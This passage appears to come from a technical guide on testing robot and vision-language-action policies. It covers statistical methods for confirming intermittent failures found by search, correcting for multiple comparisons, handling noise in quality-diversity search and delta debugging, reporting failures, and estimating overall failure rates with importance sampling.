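The agents were still learning when they produced the logs, so these changes in outcome reflect both chance and changes in the agent. If an agent had not changed between the runs, a failure followed by a pass would be exactly as likely as a pass followed by a failure, and the two would occur about equally often. The humanoid figures fit that pattern. In parking, failures that disappeared outnumber new ones by more than three to one, so that agent probably improved. Running the finished agent twice in each scenario would have measured the effect of chance directly.

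Xu and colleagues' search method ranks scenarios with a learned model of the agent and its surroundings, then runs the top 50 once each in the simulator. On the humanoid, its best version found an average of 21.5 new failures per 50 scenarios. The ranking didn't use those simulator runs, so 43% is a fair estimate of how often the proposed scenarios fail as a group, but not of how often the 21 or 22 that failed would fail again, because those were picked using the same runs. They acknowledge that failure counts from single runs are noisy.

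### A sequential test for one scenario

Confirmation rollouts rerun a found scenario with new seeds that weren't used to select it. A tester could run a fixed number of them, but a sequential test usually needs fewer because it stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Abraham Wald developed the standard version, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s.

The tester chooses two failure probabilities to tell apart, such as 5% (not worth reporting as a recurring failure) and 30% (worth reporting), and an error rate of 5% in each direction. The test keeps a running total that starts at zero:

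- after a failure, add ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79
- after a pass, add ln(0.70/0.95) = −0.31

The tester confirms the failure when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and rejects it when the total falls to −2.94. Two failed rollouts in a row give 3.58, which is enough to confirm it. Rejecting it takes ten straight passes, which give −3.05, since nine give only −2.75. One failed rollout cancels about six passes.

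| Failures so far | Confirm if the passes number at most | Reject when the passes reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cannot confirm yet | 10 |
| 1 | cannot confirm yet | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 22 |
| 3 | 7 | 28 |
| 4 | 13 | 34 |

The test confirms about 2.9% of scenarios that fail 5% of the time and misses about 4.5% of those that fail 30% of the time. Both error rates are below 5% because the total usually overshoots the limit. On average, the test needs 2.2 rollouts for a scenario that fails 90% of the time, about 10 for one that fails 30% of the time, and about 11 for one that fails 1% of the time. It confirms a scenario that fails 1% of the time only about once in 1,500 attempts.

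The test takes about 270 rollouts for the 33 failures from the invented population. It confirms 23 of the 24 scenarios that fail 30% or 90% of the time. The previous section's rule, which requires three failures in ten rollouts, confirms 18.

The test needs more rollouts when a scenario's failure probability lies between the two chosen values. At 15%, it needs about 20 on average, and the two verdicts are about equally likely. The tester can set a limit, say 30 rollouts, and list any scenario that reaches it without a verdict as undecided.

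The test can go badly wrong if the tester counts the failure that put the scenario on the list. The total then starts at 1.79 instead of zero, and one more early failure is enough to confirm that the failure recurs. For scenarios that fail 5% of the time, the false confirmation rate rises from about 3% to 19%. Every scenario on the list has failed at least once, so that failure can't help distinguish recurring failures from one-offs.

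Stopping early distorts the estimated failure rate. A tester who needs the rate of a confirmed failure should therefore fix the number of additional rollouts in advance, run them all, and compute a binomial interval from those rollouts alone.

### Many candidates and repeated looks

The 5% error rate applies to each scenario separately. If a search produced 33 candidates that each failed exactly 5% of the time, the test would wrongly confirm at least one with probability 82%. The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of candidates, here 0.05/33 = 0.0015. This raises the upper limit of the sequential test from 2.94 to 6.44, so the test needs four failures instead of two to confirm a scenario. It still rejects a scenario after ten straight passes.

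The significance level should be divided by 33, the number of candidates, rather than by the 1,000 scenarios in the search, because the confirmation rollouts are independent of how the search selected the candidates. A tester who reused the search rollouts for the test would have to correct for all 1,000 scenarios.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false report, which is stricter than most debugging requires. The method that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995 limits the expected share of false reports among the confirmed failures. The tester computes a p-value for each candidate, sorts them from smallest to largest, and finds the last one that satisfies

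p-value ≤ 0.05 × rank / number of candidates

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the 33 candidates by p-value, smallest first, and gives each a limit of 0.05 × rank / 33. It confirms the last candidate whose p-value is within its limit, along with all those ranked before it. With ten rollouts per candidate, the p-value is the chance that a scenario with a 5% failure probability would fail at least as often as this one did. It is 0.086 for two failures, 0.012 for three and 0.001 for four. About 18 candidates should fail three times or more, and the limit at rank 18 is 0.027, so the procedure would confirm them. Bonferroni would require four failures and confirm about 14.

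Checking the results after every rollout causes a similar problem. Suppose a tester runs a scenario up to 20 times, computes the ordinary binomial p-value after each rollout, and stops once it is 5% or less. If the scenario fails 5% of the time, the tester will confirm the failure about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate.

Wald's running total avoids this even if the tester never sets a lower limit. Converted back from logarithms, the total is a ratio. Each failure multiplies it by 6, and each pass multiplies it by 0.74. If the true failure probability is 5% or less, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the tester continues. Two failures with no passes bring the ratio to 36, which is above that threshold.

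Roboticists have recently developed sequential tests for comparing policies. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed one for the small samples that hardware allows, such as 10 or 50 trials. They warn that adding trials after an inconclusive result invalidates an ordinary test, but their test lets the tester decide after each trial whether to continue. It is better suited than Wald's test to checking whether a repair worked, because Wald's test needs two fixed failure rates and those of the old and new policies are both unknown.

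A guarantee that holds for a single candidate can also mislead when a search tests many. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* (Vielmetti, Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) presents a planner that searches for routes past adversaries that fire at a vehicle. The planner simulates each candidate 256 times and discards it if an upper bound on its risk exceeds 50%. The bound is correct with probability 95% for one fixed candidate, but the planner tries up to 200,000 extensions. Of every 1,000 candidates whose true risk is just above the limit, up to 50 would pass by chance. Vielmetti and colleagues rightly evaluate the final routes on 1,000 new simulations, but they don't publish how much these estimates differ from those made during the search.

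### Discarding a real failure after one pass

The opposite mistake is to rerun a failure once, see it pass, and close the report. Software teams often set up build servers to do this automatically. In the invented population, about 21 of the 33 failing scenarios would pass the first rerun. Of those, 11 have a failure probability of 30% or 90%, so a tester who dropped every scenario that passed once would lose nearly half of the 24 real problems on the list.

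Requiring a failure to recur in more automatic retries makes a tool more likely to miss intermittent failures. Suppose a tool reports a failure only when three reruns also fail. When a scenario with a 30% failure probability first fails, the tool will report it only 2.7% of the time.

A tester who knows roughly how failure rates are distributed across scenarios, for example from the pilot study, can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a passing rerun should change the verdict. For each failure rate, the tester multiplies the number of scenarios with that rate by the probability that such a scenario would produce the results seen so far. These results should include the failure found during the search, because the starting numbers already account for the many scenarios that nearly always pass.

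| Results so far | Fails 1% of the time | Fails 30% | Fails 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure in the search | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Then one pass | 45% | 51% | 4% |
| Then nine more passes | 95% | 5% | about 0% |

After one pass, the failure is still more likely than not to be real. The method's weakness is its starting population. If the pilot missed the worst scenarios, the calculation will dismiss failures too quickly. This is a reason to use the sequential test to decide whether a failure is real, and Bayes' rule to decide which scenarios to rerun first.

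### Lucky solutions in quality-diversity search

Some failure searches use quality-diversity methods to find many different failures. These methods look for a varied collection of good solutions instead of one best solution. The most widely used is MAP-Elites, which divides a space of possible behaviours into a grid of cells and keeps the best solution found for each cell, called its elite. At each step it picks some elites at random, alters them slightly, and evaluates the results. A new solution enters the grid, or archive, if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the cell's current elite. In a failure search, the solutions are scenarios and the score is the failure rate.

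An elite keeps its place until another solution scores higher, so a lucky score can block a cell indefinitely. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) reports that lucky solutions displace better ones, and that noise in the measured behaviour puts solutions in the wrong cells, so the archive covers less than it appears to. In a failure search, a lucky scenario is one where the robot happened to fail. Suppose a cell contains twenty scenarios where the robot fails 1% of the time and one where it fails 30% of the time. If the search runs each scenario once, 40% of the expected failures come from the twenty 1% scenarios.

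Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, added noise to the scores and behaviours in three tasks: a standard mathematical test function, a simulated eight-joint arm, and a simulated six-legged robot. When they re-evaluated the elites from plain MAP-Elites, fewer than 20% were in the right cell. They checked this by building a corrected archive, re-evaluating each cell's solution 50 times, moving it to the cell that matched its average behaviour, and keeping only the better one if two landed in the same cell.

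Researchers have tried several remedies during the search itself:

- Fixed resampling evaluates every new solution the same number of times and uses the average.
- Adaptive sampling, which Justesen, Risi and Mouret proposed in 2019, gives a new solution as many evaluations as the elite it challenges, unless it falls behind early. Each challenge also triggers another evaluation of the elite. One of the two versions they proposed also moves elites whose behaviour turns out to belong elsewhere and keeps reserves to fill the gap.
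- Deep-Grid, from the 2020 paper, keeps up to 50 solutions per cell, adds every new solution, and replaces a random one if the cell is full. It relies on similar solutions to stand in for repeated evaluations. Solutions that perform reliably tend to produce offspring in the same cell and gradually take it over.
- Archive-sampling evaluates each new solution once but re-evaluates everything already in the archive in every round, averaging the results.

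In the 2020 experiments, Deep-Grid had the wrong behaviour for only about 20% of its cells and did best on every measure. Fixed resampling with 50 evaluations also worked well but needed many more evaluations. Adaptive sampling without moving elites did worse than plain MAP-Elites, because its repeated evaluations stopped new solutions with lucky scores from displacing good solutions in the wrong cells.

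The comparison favours Deep-Grid in one respect, because Flageat and Cully re-evaluated each of its cells by drawing 50 solutions from it, but evaluated a single elite 50 times for the other methods. Solutions that belong on opposite sides of a cell can average out to its centre, so a correct average is weaker evidence about any one solution in the cell, but an engineer needs one particular scenario to reproduce a failure.

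In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) compared the methods again on the arm, the six-legged robot and two walking robots controlled by neural networks. They gave every method the same number of evaluations per round, from 256 to 16,384, and ran each ten times. Deep-Grid performed best on three tasks. On the hardest, a four-legged robot called Ant, Archive-sampling and a parallel version of adaptive sampling did clearly better than the rest once the budget was large enough to re-evaluate the whole archive. Plain MAP-Elites had the largest gap between apparent and corrected scores, and on one walking task it scored below a version that only tried random solutions.

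Fixed resampling did worse than expected, and plain MAP-Elites beat it at the smallest budget. Flageat and Cully suspect that fixed resampling discards unreliable early solutions that would have led to better ones. This fits the calculation in the previous section, where running each new scenario once and repeating only the failures beat repeating every scenario. Archive-sampling is close to the better of these two plans.

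The 2023 paper measures the gap as the loss in the archive's total score after correction, divided by the apparent total. For the failures from one pass over the invented population, the apparent total is 33.4 and the corrected total is 12.7, a loss of 62%. The 2023 study corrects each score by taking the median of 512 re-evaluations, which is sensible for its numerical scores. With pass-or-fail results, however, the median for a scenario that fails 30% of the time is a pass, so its corrected score would be zero. Failure searches should use the mean, as the 2020 study did.

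### Q-DEG and its four-rollout estimate

Q-DEG (Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) is a quality-diversity search for scenes in which a VLA fails. Each scene has 25 adjustable numbers, which set the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, and the colours of the table and its reflections. An optimizer proposes eight scenes at a time. A repair step moves objects as little as possible so that the scene still matches the instruction. For example, a bowl described as "next to the plate" stays next to the plate.

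The VLA then attempts each scene four times. Q-DEG takes the activity inside the network just before it chooses its first actions, reduces it to two numbers, and uses them to place the scene in a grid of 100 × 100 cells. Scenes in different cells therefore produce different activity in the policy, even if a person would find them similar. The two numbers keep only about half of the variation in that activity. π0.5 starts each action sequence from random noise, so Zhao and colleagues compute its activity in a separate pass that starts from zeros. This removes one reason a scene might land in the wrong cell, but the failure score still depends on four noisy rollouts.

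The score is

- the share of the four rollouts that failed, if at least one succeeded
- 0, if all four failed

Each cell also has a threshold, which starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards any score above it. The optimizer receives the score minus the threshold, so after one lucky score, lower scores in the same cell can still earn a positive reward. However, the threshold never falls, so many lucky scores will still leave it high.

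The researchers use the zero rule because they want to fine-tune the policy on its own successful attempts in difficult scenes, and a scene with no successes provides nothing to imitate. The rule also keeps the search away from scenes where the policy always fails. In a separate test, they drew scenes evenly from the whole permitted range, and the policies failed consistently in most of them. After 3,200 rollouts, this sampling had found no scenes with mixed results for the VLA π0-FAST and an average of 29 for OpenVLA-OFT.

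Q-DEG labels a scene feasibly adversarial if one, two or three of its four rollouts fail. For scenes with different true failure probabilities p, the table gives the chance of that label and the average score, which is p − p⁴.

| True failure probability | Chance of the label | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.01 |
| 2% | 7.8% | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75% | 0.29 |
| 63% | 82% | 0.47 |
| 90% | 34% | 0.24 |

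If the policy fails in a scene 90% of the time, all four rollouts fail with probability 66%, and the scene then scores zero. Its average score is lower than that of a scene where the policy fails 30% of the time, and scenes with a 63% failure rate score highest on average. This scoring may suit a search for training data, but it would steer a tester looking for the policy's worst scenarios away from them.

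If the tester applied the same label to the invented population, about 78 scenarios would qualify. Nearly half of these would have a failure probability of 1%, and only three or four would be among the ten worst. About seven scenarios would fail all four rollouts, and more than 90% of them would come from the ten worst. For debugging, the zero rule therefore discards the most reliable part of the results. It would be better to list scenarios that fail every rollout separately and check whether the task is possible in them, for example by having a person operate the arm or by running a scripted controller.

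The winner's curse also inflates the archive's scores, because the search objective counts the highest score in each cell. If 20 scenes that each fail 30% of the time land in one cell, there is a 79% chance that at least one scores 0.75.

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with random variation around the standard scenes and with CMA-ES, the same optimizer without the diversity grid. Each method had 3,200 rollouts per VLA, and all found hundreds of feasibly adversarial scenes. Q-DEG found the most varied scenes, as measured by distances between scene images in a vision network's feature space. CMA-ES found about as many scenes as Q-DEG for two of the VLAs and fewer for π0.5, the most robust of the three. These counts are based on four search rollouts per scene, so they include one-off failures.

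They held out 20% of each method's scenes and ran the original VLA four more times in each, along with the fine-tuned versions. These reruns serve as a confirmation test for the group. The table gives the original VLA's average failure rate in these reruns.

| VLA | Scenes from random variation | Scenes from CMA-ES | Scenes from Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 71% | 72% | 45% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 44% | 54% | 53% |
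| π0.5 | 23% | 45% | 62% |

The 23% for π0.5 shows the selection effect. Every scene in that set had failed at least one of its four search rollouts, so each had an observed failure rate of at least 25%, yet the average in the reruns was lower. The published percentages are consistent with 42 scenes and four rollouts each, which is a small sample, so the true average could be several points higher. Scenes from the adaptive searches failed much more often in reruns on this model, at rates of 45% and 62%. But an average can't confirm that any particular scene fails repeatedly. A group with a 23% failure rate could contain scenes that all fail 23% of the time, or a quarter that nearly always fail and three quarters that almost never do.

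Because the researchers reran the original VLA, the winner's curse doesn't inflate their estimate of how much fine-tuning helps. After fine-tuning on Q-DEG's scenes, π0.5's success rate rose from 38.0% to 81.8% on held-out Q-DEG scenes and fell slightly, from 98.4% to 95.6%, on the standard tasks. π0-FAST's success rate rose only from 54.8% to 56.1% on the held-out scenes and fell by seven points on the standard tasks. On a real arm, with 20 trials for each policy and task, the fine-tuned π0.5 moved to the correct bowl more consistently than the original.

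To report Q-DEG's scenes as failures, a tester would need to confirm each one. With 300 scenes and about ten new rollouts per scene, that would take about 3,000 rollouts, almost as many as the search used. Confirming only the highest-scoring scene in each region of the grid would take fewer rollouts and keep most of the variety.

### Rare failures with severe consequences

A rejected scenario may still fail in some rollouts. Ten straight passes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure probability up to 26%, so they show only that the failure is probably not frequent. That is usually enough to move on if the robot dropped a sponge, but not if the arm hit someone in the face, because one rollout has already shown that this can happen.

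Rare failures also make up 28% of all failures in the invented population. A team that fixed only the confirmed scenarios would leave these failures in place. The nine or so one-off failures in the search are a small sample of them and may share a cause that no single scenario reveals.

The sequential test can use lower probabilities for severe failures, but the number of rollouts it needs grows quickly. To tell a failure probability of 0.1% from one of 1% with the same error rates, two failures within 185 rollouts are enough to confirm the failure, while rejecting it takes 326 passes in a row. That many rollouts are often impractical on a real robot, and a severe failure that the tester can't reject should stay on the list.

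Engineers have limited time and will start to ignore a long list of failures they can't reproduce, which is a reason not to report one-offs. Simulator faults make this worse, since a physically impossible crash also looks severe. A workable compromise is to decide before the search which outcomes are severe, such as any contact with a person above a force limit, and to report all of them after a quick look at the recording. The report should give the counts, for example "one failure in the search, none in 20 confirmation rollouts", to show how rare the failure may be. Minor failures can go through the ordinary test.

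## Reproducing, reducing and reporting an intermittent failure

Suppose a search has confirmed a scenario in which a robot arm knocks over a cup in about 30% of rollouts. Before fixing the policy, an engineer has to see the failure happen and work out which parts of the scenario matter, and both are hard when most reruns pass.

### Recording a rollout so that it can be replayed

The tester should save the record during every rollout, because an intermittent failure may not return once someone decides to record it.

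| What to store | Why |
|---|---|
| Initial positions and speeds of every joint and object, read back from the simulator | Objects can shift as they settle, so the requested layout may not be the real start |
| The seed of each random number generator | Recreates the noise if the software draws its numbers in the same order |
| The policy's action noise itself | Still works if an update changes the numbers that a seed produces |
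| Versions of the simulator, graphics driver, policy and inference software, and the GPU model | Any of them can change rounding or rendering |
| When the camera took each image, and when the policy received it and returned an action | Shows whether an image arrived late |
| The trajectory and outcome | Shows where a replay departs from the original |

Most of this takes little space. If a policy draws noise for 16 future actions of seven numbers each, one draw takes 448 bytes. *SensoDat* (Birchler, Kehrer and colleagues, 2024) provides logs of 32,580 simulated drives, with the car's position and 81 simulated sensors over time, in 3.34 GB, or about 100 kB per drive. Camera images take far more space, so a tester might keep only a checksum of each one, a short code that almost certainly changes if any pixel does.

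Even with a complete record, a replay can diverge because GPU arithmetic and message timing vary between runs, and no seed controls them. Small differences can then grow. If a difference of one micrometre in the gripper's position doubles every ten control steps, it reaches a millimetre after 100 steps.

To find the source of the variation, an engineer can switch off the policy and send the recorded actions to the simulator several times. If the cup falls every time, the physics is repeatable and the variation comes from the policy or its inputs. If the results differ, exact replay is probably impossible, and the engineer has to work with the failure rate.

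### Delta debugging and why noise breaks it

Delta debugging shortens a failing test by removing parts of it as long as the failure persists. *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (Hildebrandt and Zeller, 2000) describes an algorithm that splits the test into two halves and runs each one. If a half fails, the algorithm keeps it and starts again. Otherwise it splits the test into more pieces, and tries each piece alone and then the test without that piece. It stops when removing any single remaining part makes the failure disappear. Removing several parts at once might still give a shorter failing test, but checking every combination would take too long.

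In a case study that took 139 automated runs, the algorithm reduced 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla web browser to three, and a web page of 896 lines to the one line that caused a crash. For an input with n parts, the algorithm needs n² + 3n runs in the worst case, and at most 2 log₂ n if one part causes the failure by itself.

Hildebrandt and Zeller allow a part to be any change in circumstances that influences the run, not just a line of text. For the cup, the parts could be the differences from a standard scene, such as a dimmer light, a tilted camera and a second cup on the table. The algorithm would return these to normal in groups and check whether the arm still knocks over the cup.

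All of this relies on running each candidate test once. Suppose the test has eight parts, only one causes the failure, and any test containing that part fails 30% of the time. Three correct cuts would isolate it, but the probability that all three shorter tests fail on their only run is 0.3³ = 2.7%. If one of them passes, the algorithm keeps parts that have nothing to do with the failure. Because it reuses earlier results to save time, it never reruns a test that passed by chance.

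The opposite error, accepting a candidate that fails for a different reason, is worse. If 100 candidates lack the true cause but each has a 1% chance of failing for some other reason, at least one will fail with probability 63%. The algorithm then discards the true cause and continues with the wrong failure.

*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) extended the method to find the difference between a passing test and a failing one. When a failure is intermittent, the same scenario produces both passing and failing rollouts. If the simulator is repeatable, a tester could swap stretches of action noise between a passing and a failing rollout to find the draw that causes the cup to tip.

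### Thirty runs per candidate

Valle and colleagues adapted delta debugging to noisy systems. Their algorithms look for the latest point at which a test can start and still produce the failure. In their example, a wheeled robot leaves its track at the 17th of 20 waypoints. The algorithm drops the waypoints after the 17th, then places the robot at waypoint 9 and reruns the rest. The robot still fails when started from waypoint 9 or 13, but not from 15, and the final test starts at 14.

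Their baseline runs every candidate 30 times and decides as follows:

1. It groups the original test's failures by similarity and targets the largest group, because one test can fail in several ways.
2. It counts how many of the candidate's 30 runs produce the target failure and compares the odds of failure (failures divided by passes) with the original's, using Fisher's exact test. The candidate is acceptable if the original's odds are less than 1.68 times the candidate's, or if the candidate fails significantly more often.
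3. It applies the Mann-Whitney test, which compares two sets of measurements by rank, to check that the failures themselves are alike. A p-value above 0.05 counts as a match.

If the original fails in 15 of 30 runs, a candidate has to fail in at least 12. Without the limit on the odds, Fisher's test would also accept a candidate that fails in only 7, because the difference between 50% and 23% is not quite significant with so few runs (p = 0.06). Step 3 has no such limit, so it accepts a different failure whenever there are too few runs to show the difference. Valle and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that a non-significant result does not prove two algorithms equivalent, and that warning also applies to their own acceptance rule.

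For a day with 4,000 elevator passengers, the baseline takes about 12 halvings at 30 runs each, or 360 runs. The first faster variant runs each candidate once. If the result looks like the target failure, the algorithm provisionally accepts the candidate and keeps cutting. If it doesn't, the algorithm runs the candidate 30 more times, and if the failure still doesn't recur often enough, it goes back through earlier candidates until one passes the full check. It also runs the full check on the final test. Not counting backtracking, a candidate that produces the failure 90% of the time needs 4 runs on average, and one that produces it 30% of the time needs 22. The variant therefore saves fewer runs as failures become more intermittent, which agrees with the researchers' advice to use the baseline when variation is severe.

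The other variant looks for moments when the system is at rest, such as when all elevators are standing still. It tries starting from the last such moment before the failure, then from earlier ones, and continues with the single-run method.

### Results on elevators and a wheeled robot

The elevator tests used six full days of real traffic from two buildings, with 3,105 to 6,558 passengers each. The robot tests used simulated versions of the Barcelona, Imola and Las Vegas racing circuits. The elevators' dispatching algorithm is random, and so are the robot's simulator and software timing. Valle and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times per test. They measured the reduction as the share of the time to failure that the shorter test saved.

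The single-run variant had a lower median running time and a larger median reduction than the baseline in all nine tests. The table shows how many of these differences were statistically significant.

| Comparison | Measure | Elevators (6 tests) | Robot (3 circuits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-run variant against baseline | Faster | 2 | 1 |
| | Larger reduction | 3 | 2 |
| | Failure recurs more often | 1 | 0 |
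| Resting-state variant against single-run variant | Faster | 0 (slower in 1) | 0 |
| | Larger reduction | 1 | 0 |
| | Failure recurs more often | 1 | 0 |

In the elevator tests, the gains came mainly when the failure occurred late, after at least 200 seconds of simulation. The evidence for the resting-state variant is weak. It has two gains with p-values of 0.034 and 0.019, but its comparisons involve 27 significance tests, which would produce one or two significant results by chance. In one elevator test it was slower by an average of 2,607 seconds (about 43 minutes, p < 0.0001). The text also reports that it significantly improved reproduction on the sixth elevator test, but the paper's table gives p = 0.052 for that test and shows the significant gain on the third.

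Surprisingly, the shortened tests reproduced the failure more often than the originals in every case. In three of the elevator tests, both the baseline and the single-run variant reached a 100% reproduction rate. On the robot, the single-run variant's median rate was 100% on two circuits and above 80% on the third.

### Why shorter tests might fail more reliably

Valle and colleagues suggest that long runs accumulate randomness unrelated to the failure. This is plausible, because if a run has ten stretches and each has a 5% chance of diverting the system from the path to the failure, the failure occurs in at most about 60% of runs. With two stretches, the limit is about 90%. But they did not test this explanation separately, and selection could produce the same pattern.

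The acceptance rule rejects most candidates that fail much less often than the original and accepts almost all that fail more often. Suppose the original fails 50% of the time, and a cut is equally likely to raise the rate to 70% or lower it to 30%. The rule accepts almost every 70% candidate but only 16% of the 30% ones. The algorithm keeps the original after a rejection, so the average failure rate of the test it keeps rises from 50% to 58% in one step, even though cuts don't raise the rate on average.

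A shortened test can also fail more often because its starting state already reflects bad luck in the original run. In the worked example, the robot restarts from a waypoint that it reached during a failing run. Suppose it drifts left before a bend in 30% of runs, and leaves the track in 95% of those runs but only 5% of the others. The full test fails 32% of the time, but a test that starts after the drift fails 95% of the time, because every run begins with the robot already off to the left. This matters less for the elevators, because cutting earlier passengers does not copy a position from a failing run.

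The reproduction rate is biased upward if it comes from the same 30 runs that led the algorithm to accept the test. The paper does not report whether the rate was measured on fresh runs.

A tester could separate these explanations by cutting tests at random points, accepting every cut, and taking starting states from both passing and failing runs. If the average failure rate still rose, the increase would come from the shorter length. The reason may not matter for debugging, since a test that fails 95% of the time is easier to work with than one that fails 32% of the time. But the shorter test's 95% failure rate doesn't change the 32% rate in the original scenario.

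### Disagreement between two simulators

Another approach is to treat a failure as unreliable if a second simulator doesn't reproduce it. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* introduces MultiSim, which runs every candidate road in two driving simulators during the search and favours roads that give similar results in both. The researchers tested three neural lane-keeping systems using pairs of the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. They then reran a sample of the failures five times each in the third simulator and called a failure valid if all five reruns failed. Failures found by searching in only one simulator had to recur in both of the others.

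On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in one simulator and 65% for an earlier method that searches two simulators separately and then exchanges the results. When MultiSim paired BeamNG with Donkey, the rate was 99% for one lane-keeping system but 26% for another. For the first system, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair, so searching one simulator and checking afterwards can work as well.

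"Valid" here means that the simulators agree, and the researchers did not check any failure on a real car. They suspect that Udacity's car steered less sharply than the other two, which could explain many of its failures. But those failures would still matter if the real car also steered poorly.

Intermittent failures are especially at risk. If a scenario fails 30% of the time in both simulators, a single run in each will give different results 42% of the time, even though the simulators behave identically. The scenario has a 0.2% chance of failing all five validation runs, and even a scenario that fails 90% of the time has only a 59% chance. The same paper also trained a classifier to predict which roads the simulators would disagree on, so that it could skip them. The predicted disagreements lay between the regions of failing and passing roads, where intermittent failures are also likely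 to be.

Comparing failure rates between simulators is safer. If a scenario fails 6 of 20 rollouts in one simulator and 5 of 20 in the other, the results agree. If it fails 0 of 20 in the other, the difference is probably real (p = 0.02), and the tester should look for its cause and keep the failure on the list with a note.

### A reporting template

The example below is invented and continues the case of the cup, with a search that ran each of 1,000 scenarios once.

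| Item | Example | If a report omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Cup 4 cm from the left wall, light at 40%, standard camera, replay record attached | Nobody can check the claim, so treat it as a lead |
| Search rollouts | 1 in this scenario, which failed | Assume that the failure count includes the search |
| Confirmation | 12 failures in 40 fresh rollouts, or 30% (95% interval 17% to 47%) | Treat it as a possible one-off failure |
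| Shortened test | 18 failures in 20, starting from a recorded state 2 seconds before the grasp | The stated rate may belong to a shortened test |
| Severity | Cup falls 10 cm, no contact with people | Watch the recording and don't assume that the failure is minor |
| Randomness left free | Action noise, GPU arithmetic, message timing | All the rollouts may share one seed |
| Candidates tried | 1,000 scenarios searched, 33 sent to confirmation, 23 confirmed | Expect some false confirmations |
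| Seen on hardware | 2 failures in 10 trials on the real arm (95% interval 3% to 56%) | Assume that it has occurred only in simulation |

Readers can partly correct for some omissions. If a report gives "three failures in four rollouts" without separating the search from the confirmation, the reader should remove at least the failure that put the scenario on the list. That leaves two failures in three rollouts, and the lower end of the 95% interval for the failure rate drops from 19% to 9%.

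A report that omits the number of candidates tried is harder to correct. Two confirmed failures are strong evidence if the tester tried five candidates, but if the tester tried 70 that each fail 5% of the time, the sequential test described earlier would confirm about two by chance.

A failure count can be meaningless if the reader doesn't know which sources of randomness varied between rollouts. If one fixed seed controlled all of them, 40 failures in 40 rollouts are the same rollout repeated and count as one failure.

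The hardware line should give the number of failures and trials, as well as whether the failure occurred. Two failures in ten trials are compatible with the simulated rate of 30%, but also with a rate of 5%. Ten passes in ten trials would have been fairly strong evidence that the real arm fails less often than the simulated one, since a scenario with a 30% failure rate passes ten times in a row with probability 2.8%. They would not have shown that the failure never happens on the real arm.

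## Estimating the failure rate over all scenarios

The share of rollouts that fail during a search is a bad estimate of the share that would fail in deployment. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, tested a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft. In their search, 571 of 999 simulated approaches (57%) failed, but they estimate that the network misses the runway in 0.58% of real approaches. The gap arises because the search algorithm favoured approaches where its surrogate model predicted a failure or gave an uncertain prediction.

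### Weighting the search rollouts

To correct the share, the tester needs two numbers for every scenario in the search. The first is f(x), the share of deployment in which scenario x occurs, which the tester has to state (the earlier table of targets calls it w(x)). The second is g(x), the probability with which the search drew x. The average failure rate is P = Σ f(x) p(x), and the weighted estimate from n rollouts is

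P̂ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The estimate is right on average as long as g(x) is above zero wherever a failure could happen in deployment. An acquisition rule that always runs the top-scoring scenario breaks this condition, because it gives one scenario probability 1 and the rest probability 0. The tester can instead turn the scores into probabilities, draw at random, and record the probability of each draw.

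In a large population with the proportions of the running example, 94% of scenarios fail 1% of the time, 5% fail 30% of the time and 1% fail 90% of the time. Suppose a search spends 10% of its 2,000 rollouts on the first group, 60% on the second and 30% on the third. About 902 rollouts fail, or 45%. Weighting the three groups' rollouts by 9.4, 0.083 and 0.033 respectively brings the average estimate back to 3.34%.

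The corrected estimate is still poor. Its standard error is 0.67 percentage points, compared with 0.40 for 2,000 rollouts in randomly drawn scenarios. The reliable group accounts for 28% of failures in deployment, but the search finds only two failures from that group on average. There is a 13% chance that it finds none, in which case the estimate is near 2.4% and its calculated standard error is only 0.07 points, so a tester would have no warning that the estimate was wrong.

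Drawing half of the rollouts at random from f(x) prevents this, because no weight can then exceed 2. If g(x) is the average of the two sampling distributions, the standard error falls to 0.31 points, lower than with either the search or random sampling alone.

### One rollout per scenario for a plain average

If the tester draws scenarios at random from f(x) and runs each one r times, the variance of the average failure rate is

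(r × variance between scenarios + variance within scenarios) / n

where the two variances are those from the pilot study and n is the total number of rollouts. Repeats multiply the first term and leave the second alone, so r = 1 is always best. With 2,000 rollouts, the standard error is 0.40 points for 2,000 scenarios run once and 0.83 points for 200 scenarios run ten times. The second design is about as precise as 470 single rollouts.

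A short, complete list of scenarios is an exception. If deployment consisted of exactly the 1,000 invented scenarios, running each one twice would give a standard error of 0.32 points, because no scenario would be left out by chance.

### Importance sampling when outcomes are random

Importance sampling chooses g(x) to make the weighted estimate as precise as possible. The variance of one weighted outcome is

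Σ f(x)² p(x)/g(x) − P²

Moving a little sampling probability from one scenario to another changes this sum unless f(x)² p(x)/g(x)² is the same for both. The best g(x) is therefore proportional to f(x) √p(x). *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Chen and Choe, 2017) proves this for one rollout per scenario.

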